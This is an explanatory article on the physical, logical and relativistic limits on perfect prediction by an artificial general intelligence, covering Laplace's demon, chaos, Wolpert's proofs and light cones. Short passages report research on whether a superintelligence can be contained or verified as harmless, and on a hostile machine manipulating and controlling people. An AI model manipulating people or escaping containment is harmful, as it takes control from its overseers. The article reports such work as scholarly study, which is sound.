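# Could an artificial general intelligence predict outcomes perfectly? The limits set by measurement, computation and the speed of light

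## What perfect prediction would mean

Laplace's demon is an imagined intellect that knows the exact state and laws of the world and computes its whole future from them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902) as an intelligence that could grasp, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing. If it were also "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis", it could capture the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in one formula. To it, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers introduced the word "demon".

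The idea has come back with artificial intelligence. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at almost all of those tasks, though still subject to physical law. Many people assume that its power would be practically unlimited. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson trace part of that assumption to Laplace: if the world is as predictable as his demon finds it, enough intelligence should be able to exploit that regularity in any domain.

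A perfect prediction would be completely accurate and infinitely precise. Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens, and precision is how finely it specifies what will happen. For example, a forecast that it will rain somewhere in Europe next month is almost certain to be accurate, but it is very imprecise.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, divide the demon's ability into three powers. It can observe the exact state of a system when the prediction starts, it knows the exact laws by which that state changes, and it can compute the state at any later time arbitrarily fast. Speed is necessary because a calculation of tomorrow's weather must finish before tomorrow to be a prediction.

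Laplace's demon is also assumed to take up no space, use no energy and disturb nothing it observes. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, finds that if the demon were a physical thing, quantum mechanics, chaos, mathematical incompleteness and the physical limits on computation would take away much of its power. Scientific American reported that David Wolpert has proved that any predictor inside a universe must fail on some questions, almost regardless of that universe's laws.

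Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), calls Laplace's demon a straw man that Laplace set up to discuss human ignorance. Two pages after describing the demon, Laplace wrote that the path of a molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference "is that which comes from our ignorance". His model of successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. After immense calculations, Alexis Clairaut had forecast that the comet would pass closest to the Sun toward the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counted this forecast as verified, although it was far less precise than the demon's would have been. People need probabilities to predict events that are less orderly than the motion of comets.

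### Three standards for a forecast

People judge predictions by at least three standards, and arguments about superintelligence can switch between them without anyone noticing. The strictest requires predicting the future state exactly. A more modest standard requires the best possible probabilities, given everything the predictor can know. The third requires a forecast good enough for making a decision.

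Laplace illustrated the second standard with three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Someone draws a ball from urn C. An observer who knows only that much should put the chance of black at one third. An observer who also knows that urn A holds white balls should say one half, and one who knows that both A and B hold white balls can be certain that the ball is black. None of the three is mistaken. If the universe contains real chance, even the demon can meet only this standard. As Frigg and colleagues point out, it would then give perfect probabilities instead of certainties.

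Good probabilities still depend on having the right laws. Frigg and colleagues imagine a pond in which the density of fish, as a fraction *r* of the maximum, changes from week to week. One apprentice of the demon uses the rule that next week's value is 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true rule gives a value that differs by at most 0.005 in a single week. Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from 1,024 starting values, all consistent with what an observer might have measured. After two and four weeks the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they barely did, and the apprentice with the nearly correct rule was confidently expecting the wrong densities. An apprentice with the true rule and blurred measurements kept giving sound probabilities. The example shows that a nearly correct model can give probabilities that are far from correct, though other philosophers dispute how far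 the result extends beyond this case.

The third standard can be easy to meet. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a random bet loses 2.7% on average. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) timed the ball and the wheel, calculated when and where the ball would drop from the rim, and demonstrated an expected return of at least 18%. Their model treats the last few bounces statistically. On single-number bets, an 18% return takes one correct call in about 30 spins, compared with one in 37 by luck, so a predictor can be wrong 29 times out of 30 and still make a good living. Small and Tse also cite a 2004 BBC report that three gamblers won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones.

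### A coin toss in front of a camera

Uncertainty can come from what an observer does not know, and some may come from randomness in the world itself. A coin toss illustrates the difference well because people treat it as a standard example of chance, yet physicists know almost exactly how it works.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, collected 350,757 flips by 48 people. Heads came up 50.01% of the time, so an observer who does not know the starting face can do no better than even odds. Seeing the starting face helps slightly, because the coin landed on that face 178,079 times, or 50.8%. The likely reason is that most people tilt the coin's axis of spin a little, and the wobbling coin then spends more of its flight with the original face up. The statistician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues had predicted in 2007 that the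 figure would be about 51%.

An observer with a high-speed camera and a computer could try to calculate how a tossed coin will land. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes the simplest model, which the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed in 1986. A thin coin leaves the thumb heads up, with vertical speed *u*, and spins end over end at a rate ω. It meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the coin stays up for a time 2*u*/*g* and turns through an angle of 2*u*ω/*g*. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, and tails otherwise.

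To call a coin toss in the air, a camera would have to measure the spin very precisely. A toss lasts about half a second, according to Science News. Chandra (2020), in *Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin?*, recorded the ringing of about 200 tossed quarters and calculated that they spun at 55 turns a second, give or take 10. Such a coin makes around 27 turns in the air, and the observer has to get the total right to within a quarter turn, or roughly 1%. An ordinary camera, at 60 frames a second, captures about one frame per turn, which is too few to measure the spin. At several thousand frames a second, it would capture dozens per turn, and a fast computer could in principle predict the result before the coin landed. Real coins also wobble, so the camera would have to measure that too. Diaconis's group did use a high-speed camera, but to measure the tilt of the spin rather than to call individual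 tosses, according to Su's *Are Coins Fair?*. Diaconis also had engineers build a mechanical flipper. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that when the machine launched a coin in exactly the same way, the coin landed in exactly the same way.

The same outcome of a coin toss can therefore have a probability of 50%, 50.8% or nearly 100%, and all three figures are right, because the uncertainty comes from what each observer doesn't know. A radioactive atom seems to be different. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about the atom now determines whether it will decay in the next hour, so better measurements would not help predict it.

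It is easy to misjudge which outcomes can be predicted. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used a roulette wheel to explain how tiny initial differences can decide an outcome, and assumed that nobody could measure those differences. In the late 1970s, Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and colleagues used a microprocessor hidden in a shoe to predict roulette wheels in Las Vegas.

### Determinism, initial conditions, chaos and quantum chance

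Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this from predictability. A world can be deterministic even if nobody living in it can predict it, and parts of an indeterministic world can be highly predictable. Even Newton's mechanics, which inspired Laplace, may not be fully deterministic. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape, where Newton's equations allow the ball either to stay put forever or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.

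The initial conditions have to include everything that could affect the outcome by the moment being predicted. For a coin in the air, that means its height, speed, spin and tilt. For the weather, it means the whole atmosphere and much else, including, for a long enough forecast, light and matter now on their way from outside the solar system. Each value must also be exact, which takes infinitely many digits, and every instrument gives only a finite number. So unlike Laplace's demon, which starts from the true state, any physical predictor starts from a small range of states that its measurements cannot distinguish.

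Chaos is behaviour of a deterministic system in which small differences in the initial conditions grow exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an ideal billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Two almost identical shots stay close while they rebound from the straight cushions, but each collision with the obstacle multiplies the gap, and after several collisions the paths are completely different. A tossed coin that bounces on a table is chaotic, but one caught in the hand is not, because the effect of an error in its spin rate grows only in proportion to the time in the air. *Chaotic dynamics of a bouncing coin* (2016) proves that, for a coin moving in two dimensions, any random sequence of collisions can be produced by some choice of starting conditions. Chaos limits every predictor except Laplace's demon, which knows the initial conditions exactly and so has no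 error to multiply. It is not self-evident, however, that natural systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense and not just approximately.

Quantum mechanics also limits what can be known about the initial conditions. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out exact knowledge of both the position and the momentum of a particle, and on the usual interpretation the theory gives only probabilities for what a measurement will find. Physicists and philosophers still argue about whether these probabilities reflect real chance in the world. In Bohmian versions of quantum mechanics, particles follow definite paths and the laws are deterministic. This would not help a predictor much, because on the standard account nobody could learn the particles' positions precisely enough to improve on the ordinary quantum probabilities. Quantum effects usually average out in large objects, which is why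 the mechanical coin flipper works. But chaos can undo this averaging, and Heninger and Johnson argue that it can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty into visible motion surprisingly quickly.

### The argument from physical limits

The case that a superintelligence could not predict everything usually comes in pieces. Reginald Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an essay whose argument is partly the work of the AI model Claude Opus 5, lists the speed of light, the energy and time that computation costs, and the exponentially finer data that each extra day of forecasting demands in a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson concentrate on chaos. Assembled into a single argument with a conclusion about safety, the reasoning goes like this:

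1. Finer measurement takes time, and so does longer computation. (Physics, together with the theory of computation.)
2. No signal outruns light, so news of distant events is always old, and some of it has yet to arrive. (Physics.)
3. The world moves on while an agent measures, waits and computes. (Physics.)
4. Therefore no agent inside the world can predict it with perfect precision. (An inference from physics.)
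5. Therefore nobody can rely on a superintelligence to foresee every risk. (A claim about safety.)

Delay alone is not enough to show that a prediction will be imprecise. Astronomers work from old light and slow calculations and still predict eclipses centuries ahead, because the planets move regularly enough that the calculations finish long before the eclipses happen. Delay does harm where small errors grow quickly, or where something the agent could not have seen can arrive from outside. Taken literally, the fourth step is still hard to deny, since a prediction with even one missing digit is not perfect. But it doesn't indicate the size of the error, which may be a few seconds in the time of an eclipse or large enough to make the whole forecast useless.

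The final step relies on an unlisted premise, that foreseeing a risk takes perfect precision, which is usually false. A fire insurer can't tell whose house will burn but stays in business by using good probabilities, much as Small and Tse could profit without knowing which pocket the ball would land in. Some dangers may depend on details that nobody can measure, or on laws that are slightly wrong, as in the fish pond example, and the conclusion could be true for those. Showing that would take evidence about the particular danger, which the speed of light does not provide. Because the conclusion is about "every" risk, the argument is strong against a promise that nothing will ever surprise a superintelligence, but weak against the claim that it would foresee most serious risks much better than people do.

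Arguing from similar physics, Heninger and Johnson suggest that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people and to keep precise, long-term control of them. This limit would make a hostile machine less dangerous, but it would also mean that a friendly one could not catch every danger. One reader of their essay replied that people deal with the weather both by forecasting it better and by finding ways to handle whatever comes, and that a superintelligence could do the same.

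## Proofs that no machine can predict everything about its own world

David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, found a limit on prediction that, unlike the physical limits, does not depend on facts about light, energy or measurement. It would hold even for an infinitely fast computer in a universe without chaos or quantum chance. It assumes only that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. That would be true of an AGI, which would run on hardware inside the universe, but not of Laplace's demon, which observes the universe from outside.

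### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes a simple mathematical structure shared by devices that predict, observe or remember things. Let *U* be the set of all histories of the universe that obey the laws of physics, each covering the whole of time. Every fact about the universe, such as the state of the sky over Greenwich at noon, is then a function on *U*, because each history determines it. The predictor is part of the universe, so functions on *U* also describe what it does.

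An inference device consists of two such functions:

- The setup function *X* gives the state in which the device starts, including its program, its data and the yes-or-no question that someone has put to it.
- The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Γ is any quantity with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if it can correctly answer "Does Γ have the value γ?" for each possible value γ. More exactly, for each γ there must be a setup *x* such that, in every history where *X* = *x*, the conclusion *Y* is 1 if Γ = γ and −1 if not.

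Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a miniature example with only three histories. With the weather filled in, it looks like this:

| History | Question put to the device | Its answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Will it be cloudy? | Yes | Cloudy |
| *b* | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |
| *c* | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |

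The device infers the weather because it answers each question correctly in every history where that question comes up. Its success is partly luck. The question "Will it be clear?" comes up only in history *b*, where the sky happens to be cloudy, so a device could answer it correctly without looking at any data. Lucky answers like this count under the definition, which makes the impossibility proofs stronger, because a predictor that fails such a lenient test would also fail a strict one.

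### A question that every device gets wrong

Every device has at least one quantity that it cannot infer: its own conclusion. For example, it cannot correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?" If it says yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no, and if it says no, it is wrong because its answer is no. If *Y* is the device's answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, the correct answer is always −*Y*. The device would therefore need *Y* = −*Y*, which is true of neither 1 nor −1. The proof is related to the old paradox of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars.

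Wolpert also turns this question about the device into a forecast of the world's future. Suppose the universe is deterministic, different states never merge, and a computer displays its answer at 11 a.m. Let *G* be the set of all states of the universe at 11 a.m. in which the display reads "yes", and let *H* be the set of states that these become by noon under the laws of physics. Earlier in the morning, someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside *H* at noon. If the display reads "yes", the universe is in *G* at 11 and so in *H* at noon, and the answer is wrong. If it reads "no", the universe is not in *G* at 11. Because different states never merge, it will be outside *H* at noon, so the answer is also wrong.

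A faster computer would not help, because the proof does not depend on how the device gets from its setup to its conclusion. Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* notes that the result holds even for an infinitely fast computer with unlimited time, and even for one whose input already contains the correct answer. That computer still fails because displaying the answer makes it false. Adding more predictors would not help either. If Laplace built a second demon to handle the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them, all three together would count as one device, and there would still be a question that device could not answer.

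Another device may well be able to answer the question that defeats this one, but two independent devices cannot both infer each other. A device can include a person, and Wolpert calls two such devices Alice and Bob. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if they give the same answer, and Alice is right only if they give different answers, so one of them must be wrong. The theorem requires the devices to be "distinguishable", which means that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Otherwise the two questions might never come up at the same time.

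Wolpert also defines a more demanding ability, strong inference, which resembles the way a general-purpose computer can run any other computer's program. Alice strongly infers Bob if, for any setup of Bob's and either question about his conclusion, she has a setup that forces Bob into his and makes her answer correct. No two devices can strongly infer each other, distinguishable or not. If they could, Alice would have a setup *a* that forces Bob into some setup *b* and makes her answer the opposite of his. Bob would have a setup that forces Alice into *a* and makes his answer the same as hers. Since *a* forces Bob into *b*, Bob's setup must be *b*, and the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

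A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. Wolpert calls this, "somewhat tongue in cheek", a monotheism theorem. The same computer an hour later counts as a separate device, so a physical machine could be that one device only at a single moment, and it would have to be infinite.

All of these results concern guaranteed correctness. Once the universe contains any uncertainty, the limits become much softer. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale on which 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. Consider two devices with two setups each, where the setups are independent and equally likely. If the devices infer each other with accuracies ε₁ and ε₂, then

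ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

Both can reach an accuracy of 1/2. Each answers one question about its partner perfectly and guesses the other, so it is right three times out of four.

The bound disappears if the setups are not independent. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices that nearly always face questions they can both get right, so the contradiction between Alice and Bob is still possible but hardly ever occurs. In one version, two histories have a probability of 47% each and six others have 1% each. Averaged over its two questions, each device is right about 99% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the six other histories become less likely.

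### Predicting someone who hears the prediction

Takács traces similar reasoning to Karl Popper, who in 1950, long before Wolpert, derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Kurt Gödel's work. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Popper also argued that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge, as *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) recounts. Anyone who could predict next year's discovery in full detail would already have made it. The same applies to an AI system trying to predict what it will know after its next round of research.

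In 1960 the brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who could read a person's brain and calculate what the person would choose next. The calculation may be sound as long as the scientist doesn't tell the person. But believing the prediction would change the brain state it was based on, so the person has no reason to treat it as settled.

A very simple machine can cause the same problem, so it doesn't depend on a person's free will. Suppose a computer must print at 11 a.m. whether a lamp will be on at noon. A sensor reads the printout and switches the lamp on if the forecast is "off", and off if the forecast is "on", so neither forecast can be right. Knowing exactly how the circuit works doesn't help the computer, and neither does greater speed, because the forecast has a deadline and the sensor only has to read it. If the computer's rule is to print "off" whenever it finds no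 correct answer, it can even work out that the lamp will be on, but printing "on" would make the sensor switch the lamp off.

Takács concludes from this kind of paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That is fair if the term includes the claim that someone inside the world could predict everything in it. But the lamp is deterministic, and a second computer could easily predict it if the forecast were kept secret. Secrecy does not help with Wolpert's question, because there the device has to predict its own output.

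### Announced forecasts that come true

Most people do not respond to a forecast by doing the exact opposite. Two papers published in 1954 used this to argue that a public prediction can still come true. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, covered social forecasts in general. The other, by Herbert Simon, covered election forecasts, a subject he returned to in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Both 1954 papers rely on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which guarantees that certain continuous functions have a fixed point, a value that the function leaves unchanged. If the function turns each forecast into the outcome that follows when people hear it, a fixed point is a forecast that comes true.

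For example, suppose that a traffic service announces every morning what share of a town's drivers will take the bridge, and that a high forecast puts people off. If the service announces a share *f*, the share that turns up is

0.8 − 0.6*f*.

A forecast of 0.8 would be badly wrong, because only 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 of the drivers would come. But a forecast of 0.5 would come true, because 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The service can find this value by solving *f* = 0.8 − 0.6*f*. It can also approach it by announcing each day the share it counted the day before. If the first forecast is 0.8, the next ones would be 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and so on, with each error 60% as large as the last.

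If the reaction to a forecast has no jumps, a correct forecast must exist. When the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. Wolpert similarly criticizes some earlier writers for thinking that a prediction could never allow for its own effect. Engineers already design control systems that do this.

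The argument fails if people react abruptly. If 80% of drivers take the bridge when the forecast is below 50%, and 20% take it otherwise, no forecast comes true. The lamp is an extreme case, since it can only be on or off. Critics have also objected that voters and drivers come in whole numbers, so their reactions can never be strictly continuous. This matters little when the numbers are large. If the true count is the smooth curve's value rounded to a whole driver, the forecast will be off by less than one driver.

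There can be more than one fixed point. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, although a forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true. The forecaster then partly chooses the outcome. In more complicated settings, a fixed point may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public forecasts in a model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

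### Programs that no program can foresee

The contrarian lamp has a counterpart in computer science called the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Running a program reveals the answer if it stops, but a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

Suppose that a program *H* could always predict correctly whether a program will stop or run forever. A programmer could then write another program, *C*, that runs *H* on *C* itself and does the opposite of what *H* predicts. If *H* predicts that *C* will stop, *C* goes into an endless loop, and if *H* predicts an endless loop, *C* stops. *H* is therefore wrong about *C*, so no program can solve every case of this problem. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

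Better hardware would probably not change this. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues from current physics that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine could not. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory and time. According to Fox, this would hold even for someone who threw quantum particles into a black hole and decoded the radiation that came out. A more advanced machine might solve some problems much faster, but it could not solve the halting problem.

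The motion of a physical object can be undecidable too. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional landscape of forces can imitate any computer, with the digits of its position serving as memory. Predicting whether the particle will ever enter a particular region is then equivalent to predicting whether a program will ever stop. This unpredictability goes beyond chaos, because even a predictor that knew the initial conditions exactly would have no general way to answer questions about the particle's long-run motion.

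However, real particles are unlikely to behave like this. Wolpert points out that earlier results of this type depend on infinities that no physical system could contain. Moore's particle needs a position with unlimited exact digits, and the slightest disturbance would destroy most of them. Undecidability also applies only to questions with no deadline, such as whether something will ever happen. A predictor can work out where the particle will be at noon tomorrow by simulating its motion until then.

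Stephen Wolfram's 1980s idea of computational irreducibility applies to forecasts with a deadline. Astronomers can calculate a planet's position next century without working through most of the years in between. Wolfram argued that many other systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its neighbours. One of them, Rule 30, starts from a single black cell and produces a pattern so irregular that programmers have used it to generate random numbers.

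But even without a shortcut, a computer can forecast a system by simulating each step faster than the system takes it. Irreducibility becomes a serious obstacle when the system computes about as fast as the predictor, as another advanced AI might. Irreducibility also applies to a system's full detail, which a predictor may not need. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible cellular automata become predictable once they are coarse-grained, meaning described by large-scale or averaged quantities without the fine detail.

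Some questions about what an AI system will do are also undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves that no program can determine for every program whether it will harm people. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program in isolation and carries out a harmful action if and only if that program stops. A program that could always predict harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

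Alfonseca and colleagues also apply a theorem by Henry Gordon Rice. It shows that no program can detect in all cases whether a program has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's outputs for given inputs and some programs have it while others lack it. They conclude that people might not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox disputes this step because intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well as outputs, and Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on speed. For example, a chatbot that took a year to reply would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same reply at once. Fox's objection does not affect the HaltHarm proof, and Fox still suspects that containment, properly defined, is undecidable.

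The proof concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers can choose which programs to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that engineers can assemble systems from parts whose behaviour they have already proved, and can design systems that always stop. If such a system takes inputs of *L* bits, someone could in principle check its output for all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. In practice, there are soon far too many cases to check. Melo and colleagues suggest that about 2<sup>80</sup> states is manageable, but a memory of only one megabit has around 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>.

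Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting the question to finite machines avoids undecidability only for one machine at a time. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out any single method that covers all finite systems. The proof describes a program's run as a grid of times and memory cells, and a finite grid can hold the complete run only if the program stops. The theorem matters to an inspector who must be ready for any machine that might exist, including whatever a system turns itself into. Predicting one known machine is a finite problem, which is decidable but may be far too large to solve in practice.

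### How often the impossible questions come up

None of these proofs limits how often a predictor is right. A machine could answer a trillion ordinary questions correctly and fail on the one Wolpert constructed for it without contradicting any of the theorems. Wolpert says of his own limits that "often they are not relevant", because people usually care about particular quantities, not all conceivable ones. He also proves that for any quantity with at least three possible values, some possible device can infer it.

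Solving most cases of the halting problem can be far easier than solving every case. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov found a simple method that settles the problem for nearly all programs on one standard type of Turing machine, whose memory tape has an end on one side. The fraction of programs it cannot settle shrinks towards zero as the programs get larger. The method works because most random programs soon run off the end of the tape, but programs that people write for a purpose could be much harder to judge.

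Hard cases can also be solved individually. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate undecidability with "busy beavers", the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. About 40 five-state machines were still unresolved in 2016. Experts believed they would run forever but could not prove it. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the longest-running five-state machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. Six-state machines are much harder to settle. The record holder in 2016 ran for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps, too many for anyone to wait for it to finish.

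The contrived questions become realistic when someone benefits from proving a forecast wrong. A trader who learns a rival's forecast can bet against it, and a general who learns where the enemy expects an attack can attack somewhere else. Like the lamp, they don't need to be cleverer than the predictor, but they need to learn the prediction in time. Two superintelligences trying to predict each other might not even need to see each other's forecasts. If each could work out what the other was about to conclude, then, like Alice and Bob, at least one of them would sometimes be wrong. A superintelligence that kept its forecasts from the people it was predicting would have a much easier task, and these proofs don't rule out its being right about them nearly every time.

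## What the speed of light keeps a predictor from knowing

A predictor that keeps its forecasts secret still has to wait for news, because information can travel no faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. So even if the laws of nature were deterministic and the predictor knew them exactly, it would lack some of the data it needs to be certain about the future.

### Light cones

*The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) explains the geometry with a lightning strike. On a diagram with time running upwards and space sideways, its light starts at a point and spreads in a growing circle, which traces a cone that opens upwards. This is the strike's future light cone, and nobody outside it can know that the strike has happened. The past light cone of a given place and time opens downwards and contains every event from which a signal at or below the speed of light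 could have reached that place by that time.

Two events can be so far apart in space, and so close together in time, that neither can affect the other, according to LibreTexts' *The Light Cone*. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach Earth, so if the Sun erupted four minutes ago, no telescope on Earth could show it yet.

*On Causality and Predictivity* (Anselmi, 2026) uses a diagram of two past light cones, one inside the other, to show what this means for forecasts. A predictor stays in one place and tries to predict now, at point O, what will happen there later, at point P. On the diagram, P is directly above O, and a cone opens downwards from each. P's cone starts higher, so it is wider at every level and encloses O's. A horizontal line through both cones represents a single moment in the past. It crosses P's cone from C to D, but O's only from A to B, a shorter stretch in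 the middle. Something between C and A, or between B and D, could affect what happens at P, but no information about it can have reached O.

### Why the data arrive too late

To predict an event with certainty, a predictor needs data on a full cross-section of the event's past light cone. Geroch (1977), in *Prediction in General Relativity*, expresses this using the domain of dependence. An event belongs to a region's domain of dependence if every signal that could influence the event must have passed through the region. Under deterministic laws, the state of the region then fixes what happens at the event. If the data leave out part of the cross-section, a signal from the missing part could change the outcome.

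In flat spacetime, where gravity is negligible, an event a time *T* from now can be affected by anything currently within a distance *cT* of where it will happen, where *c* is the speed of light. The predictor has received present-moment data only from its own location, so it is missing data from the rest of this ball. For a forecast one second ahead, the ball's radius is 300,000 kilometres, more than three quarters of the distance to the Moon. For a forecast one day ahead, it is about 26 billion kilometres, nearly six times the distance to Neptune.

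Older data do not close the gap. At a time *s* before now, the cross-section had a radius of *c*(*s* + *T*), but the predictor can have received signals only from within a radius of *cs*. A shell of thickness *cT* therefore always remains unseen. With data from a year ago and a forecast for tomorrow, the predictor could have received signals from 99.2% of the cross-section's volume, but the unseen shell would still be 26 billion kilometres thick.

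Geroch considers an observer who tries to get around this by sending out many helpers to record every part of the region and bring the data back. The helpers cannot outrun light, so the event has already happened by the time the last one returns. The observer can then work out what must have occurred, but that is retrodiction, not prediction. Geroch defines an observer's domain of prediction as the set of events that are not yet in the observer's past light cone but can be affected only by signals from within it. In flat spacetime, this domain is empty for every observer.

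A predictor also could not intercept an unseen signal on its way to the event. Düztaş (2018) gives a short proof in *Classical uncertainty in predicting the future*. If the signal started outside the predictor's past light cone and entered it later, a message could have followed the signal to that point and gone on to the predictor. The starting point would then have been inside the cone, contradicting the assumption. The signal must therefore stay outside the cone all the way to the event.

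The speed limit also makes prediction easier in one respect. In relativity, complete data on a ball with a radius of one light-second would determine what happens at its centre for the next second. In Newton's physics, no finite region is enough, because objects can move at any speed and arrive from any distance. Geroch describes two rocket ships that bounce a mass between them faster and faster, until the ships disappear to infinity in a finite time. The same equations allow the reverse, in which objects that were nowhere in space at the start arrive from infinity, so even the complete initial conditions known to Laplace's demon would not include them.

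### Universes in which prediction is possible

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows spacetime to be curved, and in some curved spacetimes an observer could in principle predict the future with certainty. One is the Einstein universe, in which space is finite and closes on itself like the surface of a sphere. Light from the farthest point travels only halfway round space to reach an observer, so after waiting that long, the observer could in principle have data on all of space at one earlier moment. Deterministic laws would then fix everything that followed. The Einstein universe is therefore a counterexample to Düztaş's claim that such prediction is impossible in every spacetime of a large, well-behaved class that includes it.

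Geroch's other example is more artificial. He takes flat spacetime, cuts out two discs and joins their edges, so that whatever enters one comes out of the other. An observer there can predict certain events but can never be present at them, only hear about them afterwards. Geroch found that observers can predict events in their own future only in a closed universe, one in which space is finite. Manchak (2008), in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, also proves a theorem to this effect.

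Even in a closed universe, a predictor may not be able to observe all of space. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (Lesourd, 2021) shows that in a closed universe some observer will eventually have the whole of space at an earlier moment in its past light cone, provided that no light ray outruns slower signals forever. The Einstein universe meets this condition, because once a ray has gone more than halfway round, a slower signal can reach the same point by going the other way. But in de Sitter spacetime, an idealised empty universe whose expansion accelerates, space can be finite and still have horizons that permanently hide part of it from each observer. *Prediction in general relativity* (McCoy, 2015) quotes the philosopher John Earman as saying that many of the standard models of an expanding universe also have empty domains of prediction. It also quotes Mark Hogarth,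 who concluded in 1993 that "the prospect of predicting the future looks pretty bleak".

Manchak's 2008 paper argues that a genuine predictor must also know that its prediction is certain. The prediction would then have to hold in every possible universe that fits the predictor's observations. Manchak proves that this almost never happens, because general relativity allows another universe that fits the same observations but has a hole in spacetime where the predicted event should be. The only events the predictor could still predict lie on the edge of its past light cone. More observations would not settle which universe it is in. Manchak's 2025 essay shows that even the combined data of all possible observers, at every place and time, could not determine the overall structure of spacetime, except in universes that allow a kind of time travel.

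McCoy replies that no prediction based on general relativity has ever failed because of a hole in spacetime, which is a good reason not to expect such a failure tomorrow. Demanding that a predictor rule out every such possibility sets a standard that hardly any scientific knowledge could meet.

### How much the missing data matter

McCoy makes a similar reply to Geroch and Hogarth. Physicists have used general relativity to predict the bending of starlight and the slow shift of Mercury's orbit, so a definition of prediction that excludes these seems too strict. Observers never have complete data about the past either, because light scatters on its way to them. Scientists routinely fill such gaps with reasonable assumptions, and McCoy sees no reason not to do the same for regions outside their past light cone. For example, the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the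 early universe, looks almost the same in every direction. The radiation that will arrive tomorrow is still outside today's past light cone, but cosmologists can be confident that it will look almost the same.

Anselmi argues that true prediction is impossible in principle, because a forecaster can only say what will happen if nothing interferes and check afterwards whether anything did. But Anselmi accepts that such interference is rare enough to ignore for practical purposes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a forecast must be certain to count as a prediction.

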